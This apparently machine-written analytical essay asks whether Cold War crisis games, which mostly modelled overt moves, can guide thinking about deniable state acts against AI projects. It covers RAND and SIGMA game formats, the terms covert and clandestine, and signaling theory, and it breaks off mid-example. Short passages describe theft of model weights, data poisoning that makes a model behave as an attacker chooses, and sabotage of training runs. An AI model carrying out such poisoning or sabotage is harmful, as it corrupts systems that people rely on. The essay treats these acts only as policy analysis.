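# Overt Moves in Cold War Crisis Games and Deniable Acts in AI Crises

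## Crisis games, hidden acts and AI projects: the background

In a crisis game, teams play governments in a confrontation and decide, turn by turn, what those governments do. American officials, military officers and scholars played such games during the Cold War, often to think through a US-Soviet clash that could have ended in nuclear war. Today, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University runs a series in which four to six players form a national security cabinet. Its designers built the series to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability, and researchers have also used it to study how Cold War ideas about deterrence apply to new technologies. The RAND Corporation, the California research organization where much of this gaming began, now applies the format to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. RAND's *"Day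 After" AGI Games* already number in the hundreds.

Players in Cold War crisis games mostly thought about armies, fleets and missiles. In a contest over AI, a government might instead copy a rival's model, corrupt its training data or slow its training, and hope that nobody notices. Whether the older games are much use for understanding such a crisis depends first on how they handle information.

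### How a crisis game works

*On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) gives the fullest practical account of free-form crisis games. William Jones, who worked on RAND's games from the mid-1950s, describes a game with no fixed list of moves and no formulas for deciding results. Umpires judge what would plausibly have followed, whereas a traditional war game uses prepared tables to settle who wins a battle.

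The usual version has two playing teams, Blue and Red, of perhaps four to fifteen people each. A third group, the control team, umpires the game and plays every other part, including allies, neutral countries, the intelligence services and the weather. Each playing team sits in its own room with a written scenario and a fact book on the forces it commands. The players debate for three or four hours while the game clock is stopped. They then submit a move paper containing orders to the agencies they control, messages to other governments, and instructions for contingencies ("if Red crosses the river, do this"). The control team spends another three or four hours working out the consequences, moves the clock forward by minutes, hours or days, and gives each team an updated scenario. A game consists of three or four of these cycles.

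Each side therefore learns of the other's moves only through control's descriptions. If Blue orders an air unit to a forward base, control reads the order and asks about anything unclear. A control member may have sat silently in Blue's room during the debate, to report which parts of the order the players cared about. Control then decides how well the deployment went, which Blue is not allowed to specify. Finally, it writes a description for Red containing only what Red's government would probably know in real life. Red can ask for more, and control will supply it if a real government could have had it by then. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reports on three RAND exercises, with procedures designed by Jones, in which control also screened the messages between Blue and Red and could refuse to deliver them.

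None of this works if the players hide their plans from the umpires, because an umpire who misunderstands a plan will misjudge its effects. Jones noticed that players often wanted to hide them, as a real government would, and he pleaded with them, "Do not keep secrets from control." Control therefore knows what each team did and why, and it maintains secrecy between the teams by leaving things out of what it tells them. An earlier set of RAND rules, reprinted in Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), formally required a player submitting a move to state who would learn of it, and allowed the referee to overrule the player.

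Control can therefore hide a move simply by leaving a sentence out of Red's briefing. Deciding what Red sees instead is harder. If Blue's agents secretly damage a Red factory, control must choose whether Red's managers find a bomb fragment, a burnt-out motor or only a bad month's output. Jones advised umpires to leave out bad weather and other unlucky accidents as a general rule, and not to settle uncertainties by chance, because players who feel that control is toying with them stop taking the problem seriously. That is sensible for a game about political decisions, but if nothing breaks by accident, a player who reads that something has broken has good reason to suspect the other team.

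### Four questions about a hostile act

A government that may have suffered a hostile act needs to answer four questions before it can respond sensibly:

1. Did something happen?
2. Was it deliberate?
3. Who did it?
4. What did they mean by it?

Answering the first question is called detection, and answering the third is called attribution. Specialists on cyber conflict tend to focus on attribution, but the second question can be just as hard, because machines fail on their own and employees make mistakes. The answer to the fourth determines what kind of reply makes sense. Damage meant as a warning calls for a different reply from damage meant to gain time or prepare for something worse.

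When uniformed troops cross a border, an observer can answer all four questions almost entirely from that sight. The crossing is obvious, a battalion does not cross a border by mistake, the uniforms identify the army, and the direction of march reveals much about the purpose. When an act is hidden, each question may have to be answered separately. A government that has not detected the act cannot ask the other three questions about it, and one that mistakes sabotage for a fault has no reason to look for a culprit. The questions are not always answered in that order, though. Investigators may know exactly who operated a switch and still not know whether the person did it deliberately.

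### Overt, covert, clandestine and deniable

The words for hidden acts have settled meanings in military and intelligence work, and ordinary usage blurs them.

An overt act is visible, and the party responsible is known or declared. An example is a brigade holding an announced exercise near a border under its own flag. DeVine (2022) notes in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a guide for the US Congress, that most traditional military activities are overt.

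A covert act may have effects that everyone can see, but its sponsor stays hidden. US law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends that its role will be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. For example, a government may arm rebels in another country through middlemen to hide that it paid for the weapons. DeVine's historical examples include American support for the Afghan mujahidin in the 1980s.

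A clandestine act is one whose existence is kept secret. A patrol that watches an enemy base from a hillside and leaves has succeeded if nobody at the base ever learns it was there. US Army doctrine, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Terms and Symbols* (2015), likewise distinguishes clandestine operations, in which planners focus on concealing the operation, from covert ones, in which they focus on concealing the sponsor. Under the doctrine, a special operation can be both.

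"Deniable" is the broader term, covering any covert or clandestine act whose author can plausibly disown it. For example, a naval crew sailing under a merchant flag might drag an anchor across an undersea cable, and its government might blame careless seamanship. The cable's owners would know that it had been cut, and might well know which ship cut it, but they could not easily show that anyone gave an order.

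Each kind of concealment therefore obscures the answer to a different question. A covert act leaves the third question open. A clandestine act, if it succeeds, leaves the first open, and therefore all the others. The anchor story obscures the answer to the second. Deniability also comes in degrees and can be lost. DeVine recounts that William Colby, a former director of the CIA, thought planners should assume that the American role in a covert action would eventually become public.

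Computer networks make it easier to hide both an act and its sponsor, and governments have adjusted their rules accordingly. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the US Congress classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as a traditional military activity, so they do not need the stricter approval that covert action requires. The legislators who drafted the final text complained that, outside areas of active hostilities, the Pentagon had been limited to proposing cyber operations that it could conduct openly and without deniability, which they considered far too narrow.

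### What there is to steal, corrupt or delay

An AI model such as those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's permission. Developers produce the weights in a training run, which adjusts them to fit enormous amounts of data and can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Data poisoning means placing harmful material in that data so that the finished model performs worse, or behaves as the attacker wants in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. This can be done without access to the other model's weights, by sending it many questions and collecting the answers.

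A state might fear that a rival with much better AI would gain an advantage in weapons, intelligence or industry that nobody could later undo. It could respond by working harder on its own project, stealing from the rival, or corrupting and delaying the rival's work. Theft saves the thief most of the cost of discovery, and distillation saves some of it. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies for signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement, wrote that companies which distill American models on an industrial scale develop their own significantly faster and spend less on training. They also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, which is partly why hostile use is hard to identify.

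A state that corrupts a rival's model also aims to undermine the rival's confidence. A poisoned system may fail at the worst moment for a government that relies on it. Delay is the simplest of the three. If the rival's run takes three months longer, the state has three more months to catch up or negotiate.

Poisoning, theft and delay depend on secrecy to different degrees. A poisoned model is useful to the attacker only as long as its owner trusts it, so the poisoning has to stay hidden. A thief keeps the copied weights even after the owner finds out, but will probably not get a second chance. A state that wants to delay a project can choose whether to act in secret. It could openly stop a training run by bombing the data center, but would then face an open reply.

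### The blockade and the stalled run

In October 1962 President Kennedy announced on television that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union had been installing nuclear missiles. The "quarantine", as he called it, was effectively a naval blockade, and it is one of the clearest overt acts of the Cold War.

Suppose engineers at a leading AI company find, six weeks into a large training run, that the model has stopped improving. Nobody has announced anything. The company's government, worried about sabotage, asks what happened.

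| Question | A naval blockade | A stalled training run |
|---|---|---|
| Did something happen? | Yes. Warships are turning back merchant ships. | Perhaps. Runs slow down for ordinary technical reasons. |
| Was it deliberate? | Yes. A fleet does not take up such positions by accident. | Unclear. Faulty chips, a software error, bad data and sabotage can look alike. |
| Who did it? | The government whose flag the ships fly, and which announced it. | Possibly nobody. Otherwise an insider, a competitor or one of several states. |
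| What did they mean by it? | The government has stated its demand. | If there was an attacker, no message came with the damage. |

The last row of the left-hand column is slightly oversimplified. Soviet leaders could read Kennedy's demand, but they still had to guess what he would do if they refused it. Averch and Lavin quote Walt Rostow of the State Department, who wrote in 1964 that further steps would have followed if the first limited one had failed. Declaring a purpose makes clear what the sender wants, but not how far the sender will go. The blockade was also a reply to a secret act. Kennedy said afterwards that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, must have thought he could install the missiles unnoticed and that the United States would then accept them.

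The right-hand column is also an extreme case. Most hidden acts against an AI project would fall somewhere between the blockade and the stall. If stolen weights turn up for sale, for example, the owner knows that something happened and that it was no accident, so only the last two questions remain. The stall is even harder to interpret from abroad. A rival government may never hear of it, and if it does, it must also consider whether the company, or the company's government, stopped the run on purpose.

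### Two claims to test

People who doubt that Cold War gaming is much use for understanding AI can argue that the games mostly modeled overt acts, and that this makes them a poor guide to AI crises.

The first, historical claim is that moves in Cold War crisis games were mostly overt. Secret moves were possible. The teams that Averch and Lavin describe could order covert moves, including some they intended to leak, and Emery records that the referees in one RAND game could pass the other side part of a move or a false version of it. But these rules do not show how often players used secrecy, or whether their opponents were ever left unsure that an act had taken place. Testing the claim requires evidence of what players did and what their opponents then read.

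The second claim does not follow automatically from the first, and it depends partly on what one wants from a guide. Jones warned that free-form games cannot confidently predict events, and Averch and Lavin said much the same of theirs, so it would be unfair to fault the games for failing to forecast an AI crisis. Goldhamer and Speier, who helped create one of the first RAND games, recommended the technique in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) for education, for trying out strategies before they are needed, and for finding questions that need research. The doubters have a case if the lessons people took from the games depend on each side knowing what the other had done. Their case is weaker if those lessons hold for a government that can see only that a run has stalled, or if the control team's traditional power over what each side learns is enough to include hidden acts in the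 game.

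## What counted as a move in Cold War crisis games

Judging whether Cold War crisis games were mostly about overt acts requires looking separately at each game's format, its starting scenario and the moves the teams chose. The rules may permit secret moves that no player ever makes, and players may respond to a scenario full of secret agents with an air strike that they announce in advance. The surviving accounts of the main American games describe the formats better than the moves.

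### Sabotage on an open board

In the mid-1950s two groups at RAND built rival games, both called the Cold War Game. RAND's mathematicians, chiefly Alexander Mood, Olaf Helmer and J. O'Connell, built the earlier one. They hoped to use it to test strategies, so they wanted fixed rules, a limited set of moves and effects they could express in numbers. For two weeks the players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities.

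*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* quotes a memorandum in which Helmer set out what the players could do. They could make alliances and trade agreements, gain control of countries, acquire foreign bases, move forces in peacetime, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. They could also use underground organizations to sabotage a country's military effort, hold back its economy with strikes, and try to overthrow its government.

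Sabotage and subversion by an underground organization are covert acts by any ordinary definition. But the mathematicians used pegs and chips on boards, and each player could see as much of the other players' boards as the layout of the room allowed. Staff of RAND's systems research laboratory, where the players met, objected that this made it "just a game" and left the referees unable to control what each player knew. A real government whose factories are failing has to work out whether saboteurs are responsible. A player in the mathematicians' game could, at least in principle, look across the room. (The archives do not explain the boards well enough to show exactly what a sabotage move looked like.)

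The rules also specified the effects of moves, so nobody had to estimate damage or argue about its cause. In one class of hydrogen-bomb attack, for instance, the target lost 50 percent of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military strength.

Players in RAND's first Cold War Game regularly subverted one another's countries, in addition to using armies and diplomatic notes. When the only political scientist among them complained that the game allowed no real political action, Helmer replied that threats, bribes, intrigue, psychological warfare and internal subversion had gone on throughout. There was probably little doubt about who was behind the subversion. Whether a move works as a covert act in a game depends on what the other players learn of it, whatever the rules call it.

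### Secret moves and the Committee on Nature

RAND's social scientists, including Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, thought the mathematicians' design was unrealistic, so they built their own game and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior Foreign Service officers joined the RAND staff for the last round, and all thirteen team members spent nearly all their time on it for a month.

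In this game, the American, Soviet and West European teams could attempt anything the referees thought their governments capable of, rather than choosing from a list of moves. The Soviet and European players had to act as they believed those governments would, while the American team could try whatever strategy it judged best.

Emery reprints Andrew Marshall and Paul Kecskemeti's rules for this game, and a reader can follow a secret move through them. Suppose the Soviet team wants to finance a strike in the French ports.

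1. The team tells the referee orally what sort of move it has in mind and when it would happen. The referee decides whose turn comes next.
2. If the turn is theirs, the Soviet players write the move down with a date. They also state who will and will not know about the move and the motive behind it.
3. The referee may ask for a report on why they are doing this and what they expect to follow.
4. The referee considers whether the Soviet government could really do it. The players can argue the point, and may have to amend the move or pass.
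5. The referee decides what the other teams hear, which may be the whole move, part of it, a false version or nothing.
6. Later, the referee can change who knows. The rules allowed for the pattern of access to information to shift as the game went on.

Because of the sixth step, a secret could hold for one round and come out in the next, so the French team might learn in the autumn who had paid for a strike in the spring. A game that settles secrecy once, when the move is made, cannot show how a government deals with a secret that gradually gets out.

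The social scientists also set up a Committee on Nature to supply events that no government had caused. Goldhamer and Speier's examples were technological developments, the deaths of important people, political action by private groups, famines and popular disturbances. Under the rules, the committee's members could make moves on the same footing as the governments. Goldhamer thought them vital because without them the game would represent only what governments chose to do.

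The committee also makes hidden acts harder to attribute. If French players read that the dockers have stopped work, the cause may be Moscow or Nature. In a game with only government moves, they could be sure that some government was behind it. For players to wonder whether an event was deliberate, teams must be able to act unseen, and real misfortunes must also occur that could be confused with their acts. The social scientists' 1955 game met both conditions, but a game that follows Jones's later advice to leave out accidents meets only the first.

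The surviving record of play shows much less secrecy than the rules do. The Soviet team went on modernizing its forces while following a "peaceful" foreign policy and, according to the record, avoided "sensationally aggressive moves". This divided the NATO players, who began to question the whole strategic concept for a war in Europe and did not want to spend heavily on weapons until convinced that they would make sense. The French team kept changing its commitments, which greatly frustrated the Americans. The allies' discussions then produced an analysis of the terms on which the United States might share nuclear weapons with them.

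The other teams could see all of these policies. The Western players struggled to decide what the Soviet policy meant. Emery chose the examples to show how realistic the game was and how heavily decisions weighed on the players, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone used the secrecy that the rules provided.

### Crisis games at MIT

The social scientists' game spread to MIT when W. P. Davison of RAND took leave to teach there and directed a political game. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political science professor who had worked at the State Department, learned of it. In 1958 and 1959 Bloomfield and Kecskemeti ran a game about a crisis that followed the demise of the Polish government.

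Reid Pauly, whose work Emery summarizes, provides the most systematic evidence on what players did in games of this kind. He examined 26 games played between 1958 and 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Experienced officials and strategists were more reluctant to use them than other players. Pauly's count is good evidence of nuclear restraint, but a nuclear strike is about the most conspicuous thing a government can do, and the count does not show how many covert operations the same teams ordered.

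The economist Thomas Schelling gave the crisis game much of its character. Jones credits him with developing the free-form version at RAND in the mid-1950s, with some help from Jones himself. According to Jones, war games at the time had too little politics in them, and earlier political games had neglected military force. The new format was meant to combine the two, so its moves would tend to involve troops, ships and aircraft.

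*Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a short account, points to other ways in which the Cold War suited such games. There were two main adversaries, whose dealings mattered much more than anyone else's, so two teams could play them and control could play the rest. The stakes were high and time was often short, which brought decisions to the top leaders. A clash of this kind fits into a few days of play much better than a campaign of subversion that takes two years to have any effect.

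### Three European crises, with covering notes

The three RAND exercises that Averch and Lavin described in 1964 were set in imagined crises of the later 1960s, in northern, central and southern Europe. In each, the United States was at a local military disadvantage. The games differed in how well a team could hide what it was doing.

The northern exercise filled two afternoons. The teams debated in separate rooms for about an hour, then met and openly explained their contingency plans to each other. Control ruled on what would have happened, and the teams went away to plan again. This exchange of plans repeated the fault of the earlier open boards, and Averch and Lavin listed it among the serious defects of RAND's design because seeing the other side's preparations unrealistically affected each team's next, supposedly secret, plans.

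For the central exercise, the designers dropped the open meetings, and the players wrote their plans only for the control team. A team could order military, diplomatic, economic, psychological and covert moves, as well as planned leaks. It could also make public announcements and send messages by diplomatic note or "hot line". For the southern exercise, the teams met on alternate mornings over two weeks, which gave them more time to research and to respond to the other side's latest moves.

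Players had a wide choice, but the behavior Averch and Lavin describe is nearly all overt. In the first two exercises, Red took territory by force or tried to change the legal status of Berlin. In the third, it exploited a quarrel between two smaller countries. Blue tried to restore the previous position, Red matched Blue's steps one for one, and Red wrote to Blue's allies to warn them of the dangers. Averch and Lavin write that military actions "were not permitted to speak for themselves", and both teams sent a diplomatic note with each one.

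The players valued secrecy before a move. They timed their notes to prevent counteraction and achieve as much surprise as possible, and Blue made several moves mainly to shock Red. Surprise requires secrecy only until the act takes place, and in these games the attacker then admitted everything in writing. An attacker who wants to deny an act needs the secrecy to last afterwards, and Averch and Lavin give no example of a team that tried to achieve this.

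They attribute much of this openness to the games' format. Red and Blue had contact only through the screened notes and hot-line messages. There were no private talks between ambassadors and no informal agents whose words a government could later disown. With so few ways to explain themselves, teams sent notes and moved troops together, because troop movements alone risked being misunderstood and a note alone tended to make a team look weak.

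Averch and Lavin also noticed that players stuck to familiar moves. A small team working against the clock lacks expertise in many areas of foreign policy and has little reason to try unfamiliar ones, and players probably felt that actions with diffuse or delayed effects would make no difference in the game. Averch and Lavin do not say which actions they had in mind, but sabotage and subversion fit the description. For example, a covert operation that takes six months to do any damage would have no effect in a game that covers two weeks.

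Averch and Lavin's memorandum is about method and leaves the substantive findings to later reports. Teams may have ordered covert operations that the two had no reason to mention. The exercises are therefore good evidence that the format pushed players toward declared acts, but weaker evidence that players committed no undeclared ones.

### Confusion that came from control

In the southern exercise, both teams tried to win over the same smaller country, which control was playing. Blue sent it a note and got no reply. Red learned that the country's loyalties were wavering. Each team drew conclusions and changed its plans, and Red indicated that it was ready to accept Blue's terms. Control wanted the exercise to continue, so it changed the country's behavior. Both teams' conclusions turned out to be wrong, but only because of this later change.

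Averch and Lavin accepted this as a legitimate way to keep a game going, though it made the game less realistic. They also thought some of the misunderstandings between Red and Blue were too artificial, because control tended to block sources of information that a real government would have had. Blue's military section saw Red only through control and Blue's own political leaders, and it also found its picture of Red too heavily filtered.

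These problems would matter more in a game about hidden acts. Players might miss sabotage because it was well hidden or because control left out a report that any competent intelligence service would have supplied, and the teams' decisions would look the same in both cases.

Jones warned in 1985 that a free-form game cannot adequately represent the many staffs and systems at work in a national crisis, so it reveals little about their procedures. This limit may be tolerable in an overt crisis, because the leaders whom the players represent can mostly see what has happened. After a hidden act, leaders depend on those staffs to examine the wreckage, question employees, compare intercepted messages and report how confident they are in their findings. Because the control team plays the intelligence services, the players receive the results of an investigation without conducting one.

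People also used free-form games to explore problems other than armies facing each other across a border, including, as Jones notes, responses to terrorist actions. Terrorists may or may not want to be known, but a government responding to them cannot assume that it is dealing with another government.

### Infiltration in the SIGMA games

From 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had their own gaming staff at the Pentagon, the Joint War Games Agency. Its *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) covers a game about Vietnam that three teams of about fifteen officials and officers played that April. A second game, SIGMA II-64, followed in September.

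Both games included infiltration. The first concerned the Viet Cong insurgency in South Vietnam, which North Vietnam supported and supplied. It opened with the capture of an American flier, which exposed the quietly growing American role in the war. Seymour Weiss of the State Department commented that an airman would very likely be captured sooner or later, and that this would be hard evidence of American involvement. The players therefore took over as the United States was losing its ability to deny a covert act.

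In the scenario for SIGMA II-64, infiltrators from the north had raised the Viet Cong to 40,000 men, and three brigades of North Vietnamese regulars had slipped into the northern provinces of the south. Chinese pilots were flying for North Vietnam as "volunteers", a label that barely hid their government's help. The infiltration continued during play. Published summaries of the two games do not mention covert raids.

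The infiltration comes closer to a clandestine act than anything in the European exercises, because infiltrators try not to be noticed. But the players learned from the scenario how many men there were and where they had come from, so they could disagree about how to respond without first having to establish that anyone was there.

### The moves, sorted

The table sorts acts from these games by what they would have been in the real world. It includes some that scenario writers, rather than players, introduced.

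| Game | Overt | Covert | Clandestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND mathematicians' Cold War Game, mid-1950s | Trade agreements, alliances, foreign bases, conventional and atomic attacks | Strikes, sabotage and attempted coups by underground organizations | None described |
| RAND social scientists' Cold War Game, 1955–56 | Soviet economic, cultural and political initiatives; allied talks on sharing nuclear weapons | Rules allowed them; none described | Rules allowed them; none described |
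| RAND's three European crises, reported in 1964 | Seizures of territory, pressure on Berlin, military moves with notes attached | Allowed from the central exercise on, including moves meant to leak; none described | None described |
| SIGMA I-64 and II-64, 1964 | American deployments and bombing | The American role before the flier's capture; Chinese "volunteer" pilots | Infiltration from North Vietnam |

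Some entries could be classified differently. Infiltration is clandestine while the men are on the trail. It becomes covert once the south knows they have arrived but the north denies sending them. Sabotage can be either, depending on whether the factory's managers realize it was sabotage.

"None described" also means different things in different rows. For the mathematicians' game, it probably reflects how hard it would have been to do anything unnoticed on the boards, but for the social scientists' game it may only reflect which episodes people later wrote about.

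### The argument inside RAND

In 1964, the year of the SIGMA games, Robert Levine, Schelling and Jones disagreed about what such games were good for and sent one another drafts through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the argument still relevant enough to publish decades later as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). The paper covers gaming in general, but much of it bears on hidden acts.

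Levine, the skeptic, worried that players would come to regard a plausible scenario as probable simply because they had lived through it and not the alternatives. He complained of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people", meaning invented events and players who differ from the leaders they represent. He also expected readers to treat a game's results as confirmed conclusions about policy if the wording at all allowed it.

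His first worry applies to the choice of moves. If officials repeatedly play crises in which Red crosses a border, they may come to assume that crises start at borders. They would have learned this from the scenario writers, and would still not know how often real crises start in some other way.

Schelling defended games on the grounds that they could do things a person thinking alone could not. He required at least two separate centers of decision, neither privy to the other's planning or able to know directly everything the other was deciding. Such a game can produce misunderstanding, bargaining, dares, intimidation and what he called "uncertainty about what each other has already done or decided on". So for Schelling, one purpose of a crisis game was to create doubt about what the other side had already done. By his standard, RAND's northern exercise was hardly a game, since the teams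 explained their plans to each other.

Schelling compared judging how obvious something is to another party with judging a picture that has a face hidden in it. The person who drew the picture cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because they already know where it is. The only way to find out is to show the picture to somebody else. The same holds for sabotage. A planner who knows that a breakdown was deliberate is poorly placed to judge how suspicious it looks. Giving the evidence to a team that has not been told is a sensible way to find out, provided that control has not made the clues too obvious or too subtle.

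Jones addressed the charge of ersatz history. He thought a designer could write a perfectly usable scenario set three or four years ahead by starting from current newspapers and adding only the equipment expected by then. Long-running disputes, such as those between Israel and its Arab neighbors or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, would probably still be going on. He granted that this method was imperfect but said he could think of worse ones, such as fighting the last war again.

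This defense is persuasive for scenarios about open disputes but less so for scenarios about secret ones, because newspapers mostly report what their reporters can see. A designer who begins with the front page will find quarrels, troop movements and speeches, but will miss successful clandestine operations, however important, unless somebody on the design team knows about them and is free to use them.

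### How far "mostly overt" holds

The rules of some of the most influential games allowed hidden moves, so it is wrong to describe the moves those rules permitted as "mostly overt." The social scientists at RAND gave players a way to hide moves in 1955, and RAND's designers expressly allowed covert moves in the central European exercise. "Mostly overt" is close to right for the rules of the mathematicians' boards and the northern exercise, although people at RAND criticized both at the time for showing the players too much.

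Scenarios varied by region. The European crises were about territory and the status of Berlin, which nobody could contest in secret for long. The Vietnam games had to include infiltration because it was central to the war.

The claim is best supported by the moves that players chose. Outside the mathematicians' game, where subversion was common, the accounts mostly describe deployments, notes, threats and alliance diplomacy. Players' recent experience may have contributed. The Cuban missile crisis had centered on an openly declared blockade, and in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider says that participants in the 1964 games often referred back to what they had learned from that crisis. She adds that the civilians around Defense Secretary Robert McNamara were also influenced by thinkers such as Schelling.

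In describing these games, Emery wanted to explain nuclear restraint, Pauly counted nuclear use, and Averch and Lavin compared procedures. None of them counted secret moves, so the impression that play was mostly overt is reasonable but not based on a count.

These accounts better support a narrower claim, that when they describe a hidden act, the other side usually knew of it from an open board or from the scenario. None describes a team spending a session trying to decide whether a breakdown was sabotage or bad luck, though the social scientists' rules made such a session possible. To find out whether one ever took place, a historian would have to compare the teams' secret move papers with the briefings the referees gave their opponents.

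## Why visible moves carry information

In RAND's European crisis exercises, the teams sent a diplomatic note with each military move, partly because a note alone tended to make a team look weak. Signaling theory, the branch of game theory that studies what people can learn from each other's choices, offers an explanation. A government that would fight over Berlin and one that would give way can send identical notes, so the reader learns little from the wording. Moving a division costs money and carries some risk, and a government that expects to give way has less reason to accept either.

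Theorists use "resolve" to mean how much a government will sacrifice or risk to get its way, which other governments cannot observe directly. An overt move carries information about resolve when only a resolute government would make it.

### Burned bridges and shared risks

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes an army with a bridge behind it. An enemy who thinks the army will retreat may keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy must decide whether to attack troops who have to fight because they cannot leave. The army gains by giving up the option to retreat, but only if the enemy knows it has done so. An enemy who has not heard about the bridge will keep coming, and the army will have lost its line of retreat for nothing.

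Governments can also commit themselves by putting their reputations at stake. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on defending Formosa (Taiwan). Schelling thought its main audience was in the Soviet bloc, and that the public ceremony both announced the American obligation and increased it.

A state can also show resolve by accepting a risk that both sides share. The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States not to escalate. As Schelling put it, the threat in Berlin was to start a process that might quickly get out of hand. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, a game-theoretic study of the Cuban missile crisis, call this a probabilistic threat: the state arranges in advance that defiance may lead to disaster, and gives up some control over whether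 it does.

Mobilizing an army near a border can both make it embarrassing for the government to send the troops home with nothing gained and make a clash more likely while they are there.

The Cuban blockade was harder to design. American warnings had failed to keep the missiles out, so Kennedy had to make the Soviet Union remove them, which Schelling calls compellence. The missiles could stay where they were unless Kennedy acted, and he needed a move that would hand the decision back to Khrushchev without starting anything irreversible. Once the fleet was in place it could wait, and the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its ships whether to seek a collision. Schelling says the Russians had the "last clear chance" to turn aside, a term he borrows from accident law. The navy could physically have let the ships through, but Kennedy's declaration had made that almost impossible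 diplomatically.

A visible act can also reveal hesitation. Khrushchev kept studying the blockade after it began. Dixit and colleagues recount that the US Navy let a tanker pass without boarding it and released the freighter *Marucla* after a cursory inspection. Khrushchev had offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but the next day he also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The mild enforcement seems to have emboldened him, as did some conciliatory articles in American newspapers.

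### Jervis on what is hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the problem from the observer's side in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an appreciation of his work, describes the book as combining Schelling's interest in bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves to others. Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are too burdensome or too much a part of the actor to fake.

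Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, points out that Jervis's two categories roughly match what theorists now call cheap talk and costly signaling. A modern "costly signal" is therefore closer to what Jervis called an index.

In Jervis's terms, a country's announcement that it will mobilize is a signal, while the troop trains and empty barracks are indices. Kennedy's demand that the missiles leave Cuba was a signal, and the warships he sent were an index of what he was prepared to do.

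Jervis did not think that spending money was enough to make an act convincing. Defense Secretary McNamara had claimed that nobody would spend $2 billion strengthening nuclear weapons they had decided never to use. According to Slantchev, Jervis objected that the money was already gone, the sum was relatively small, and such spending could not change the balance of power quickly enough. Slantchev agrees that past spending cannot make a government more willing to carry out a threat, but it can still reveal how much the government cares if the sum is large for that country. Some countries may be too rich to prove anything this way.

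### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) analyzed two kinds of costly signal separately. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, and the money is gone whether or not the rival backs down. A leader ties their own hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties that people at home will impose if the leader fails to carry out a threat. If nobody challenges the threat, the leader faces no penalty.

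Fearon's model produced two main results:

- **Bluffing.** In equilibrium, when each side is doing the best it can given what the other does, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. A resolute leader can send a signal slightly too expensive for a bluffer to copy. The rival can then treat anything smaller as a bluff, which leaves bluffers with nothing to gain.
- **Which signal pays better.** Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they avoid paying when the threat works. But this also creates a greater risk of war, since a leader who has made retreat too expensive may have to fight a rival who was never going to be deterred.

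Fearon acknowledged that the first result is puzzling because real leaders sometimes do bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one explanation. A mobilization costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chances of winning a war and so makes fighting more attractive compared with giving in. It therefore both sinks costs and ties hands, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects.

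A mobilization can also tie a leader's hands politically. Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that it creates audience costs at home and abroad unless the government mobilizes in perfect secrecy.

Running the blockade fleet cost money every day, and Kennedy's televised demand made retreat embarrassing. Dixit and colleagues write that Kennedy knew a weak response would hurt his party in the upcoming congressional elections. Abandoning a public demand would presumably have hurt it more.

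Quek adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. Installment costs, such as the cost of running a nuclear base after building it, arise in the future whatever the rival does. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

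The alert of American nuclear bombers during the missile crisis resembles a signal with an installment cost, which keeps working only while the sender keeps paying and the rival keeps watching. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) quotes the record of a meeting at which McNamara discussed ending the alert. He said that the Russians would know immediately if the United States reduced its state of alert. He also wanted the bombers to stand down as soon as possible, because the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

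### A worked example

Suppose a state wants its rival to back down in a dispute. Success is worth 100 to a resolute state and 40 to an irresolute one. The rival does not know which type it faces and thinks the two equally likely. An open mobilization lowers the state's payoff by 50.

The example rests on four assumptions:

- The state pays for the mobilization whether or not it works.
- The rival backs down if it sees the mobilization, knows whose it is, and believes that only a resolute state would have paid for it.
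- The rival presses on if it sees nothing. The state then gains nothing from the dispute.
- An act that the rival notices but cannot trace has the same effect as one it never notices.

If the mobilization is visible, a resolute state gains 100 and loses 50, for a net gain of 50. An irresolute state would gain 40 and lose 50, so it does not mobilize. Because only a resolute state mobilizes, the rival learns which type it faces either way.

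Now suppose the state acts in secret, and the rival has only a 0.4 chance of seeing the act and tracing it. (It might notice eight such acts in ten and trace half of those.) The resolute state's expected gain falls to 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is less than the 50 it gives up by acting. Acting would leave it 10 worse off on average, so it does nothing.

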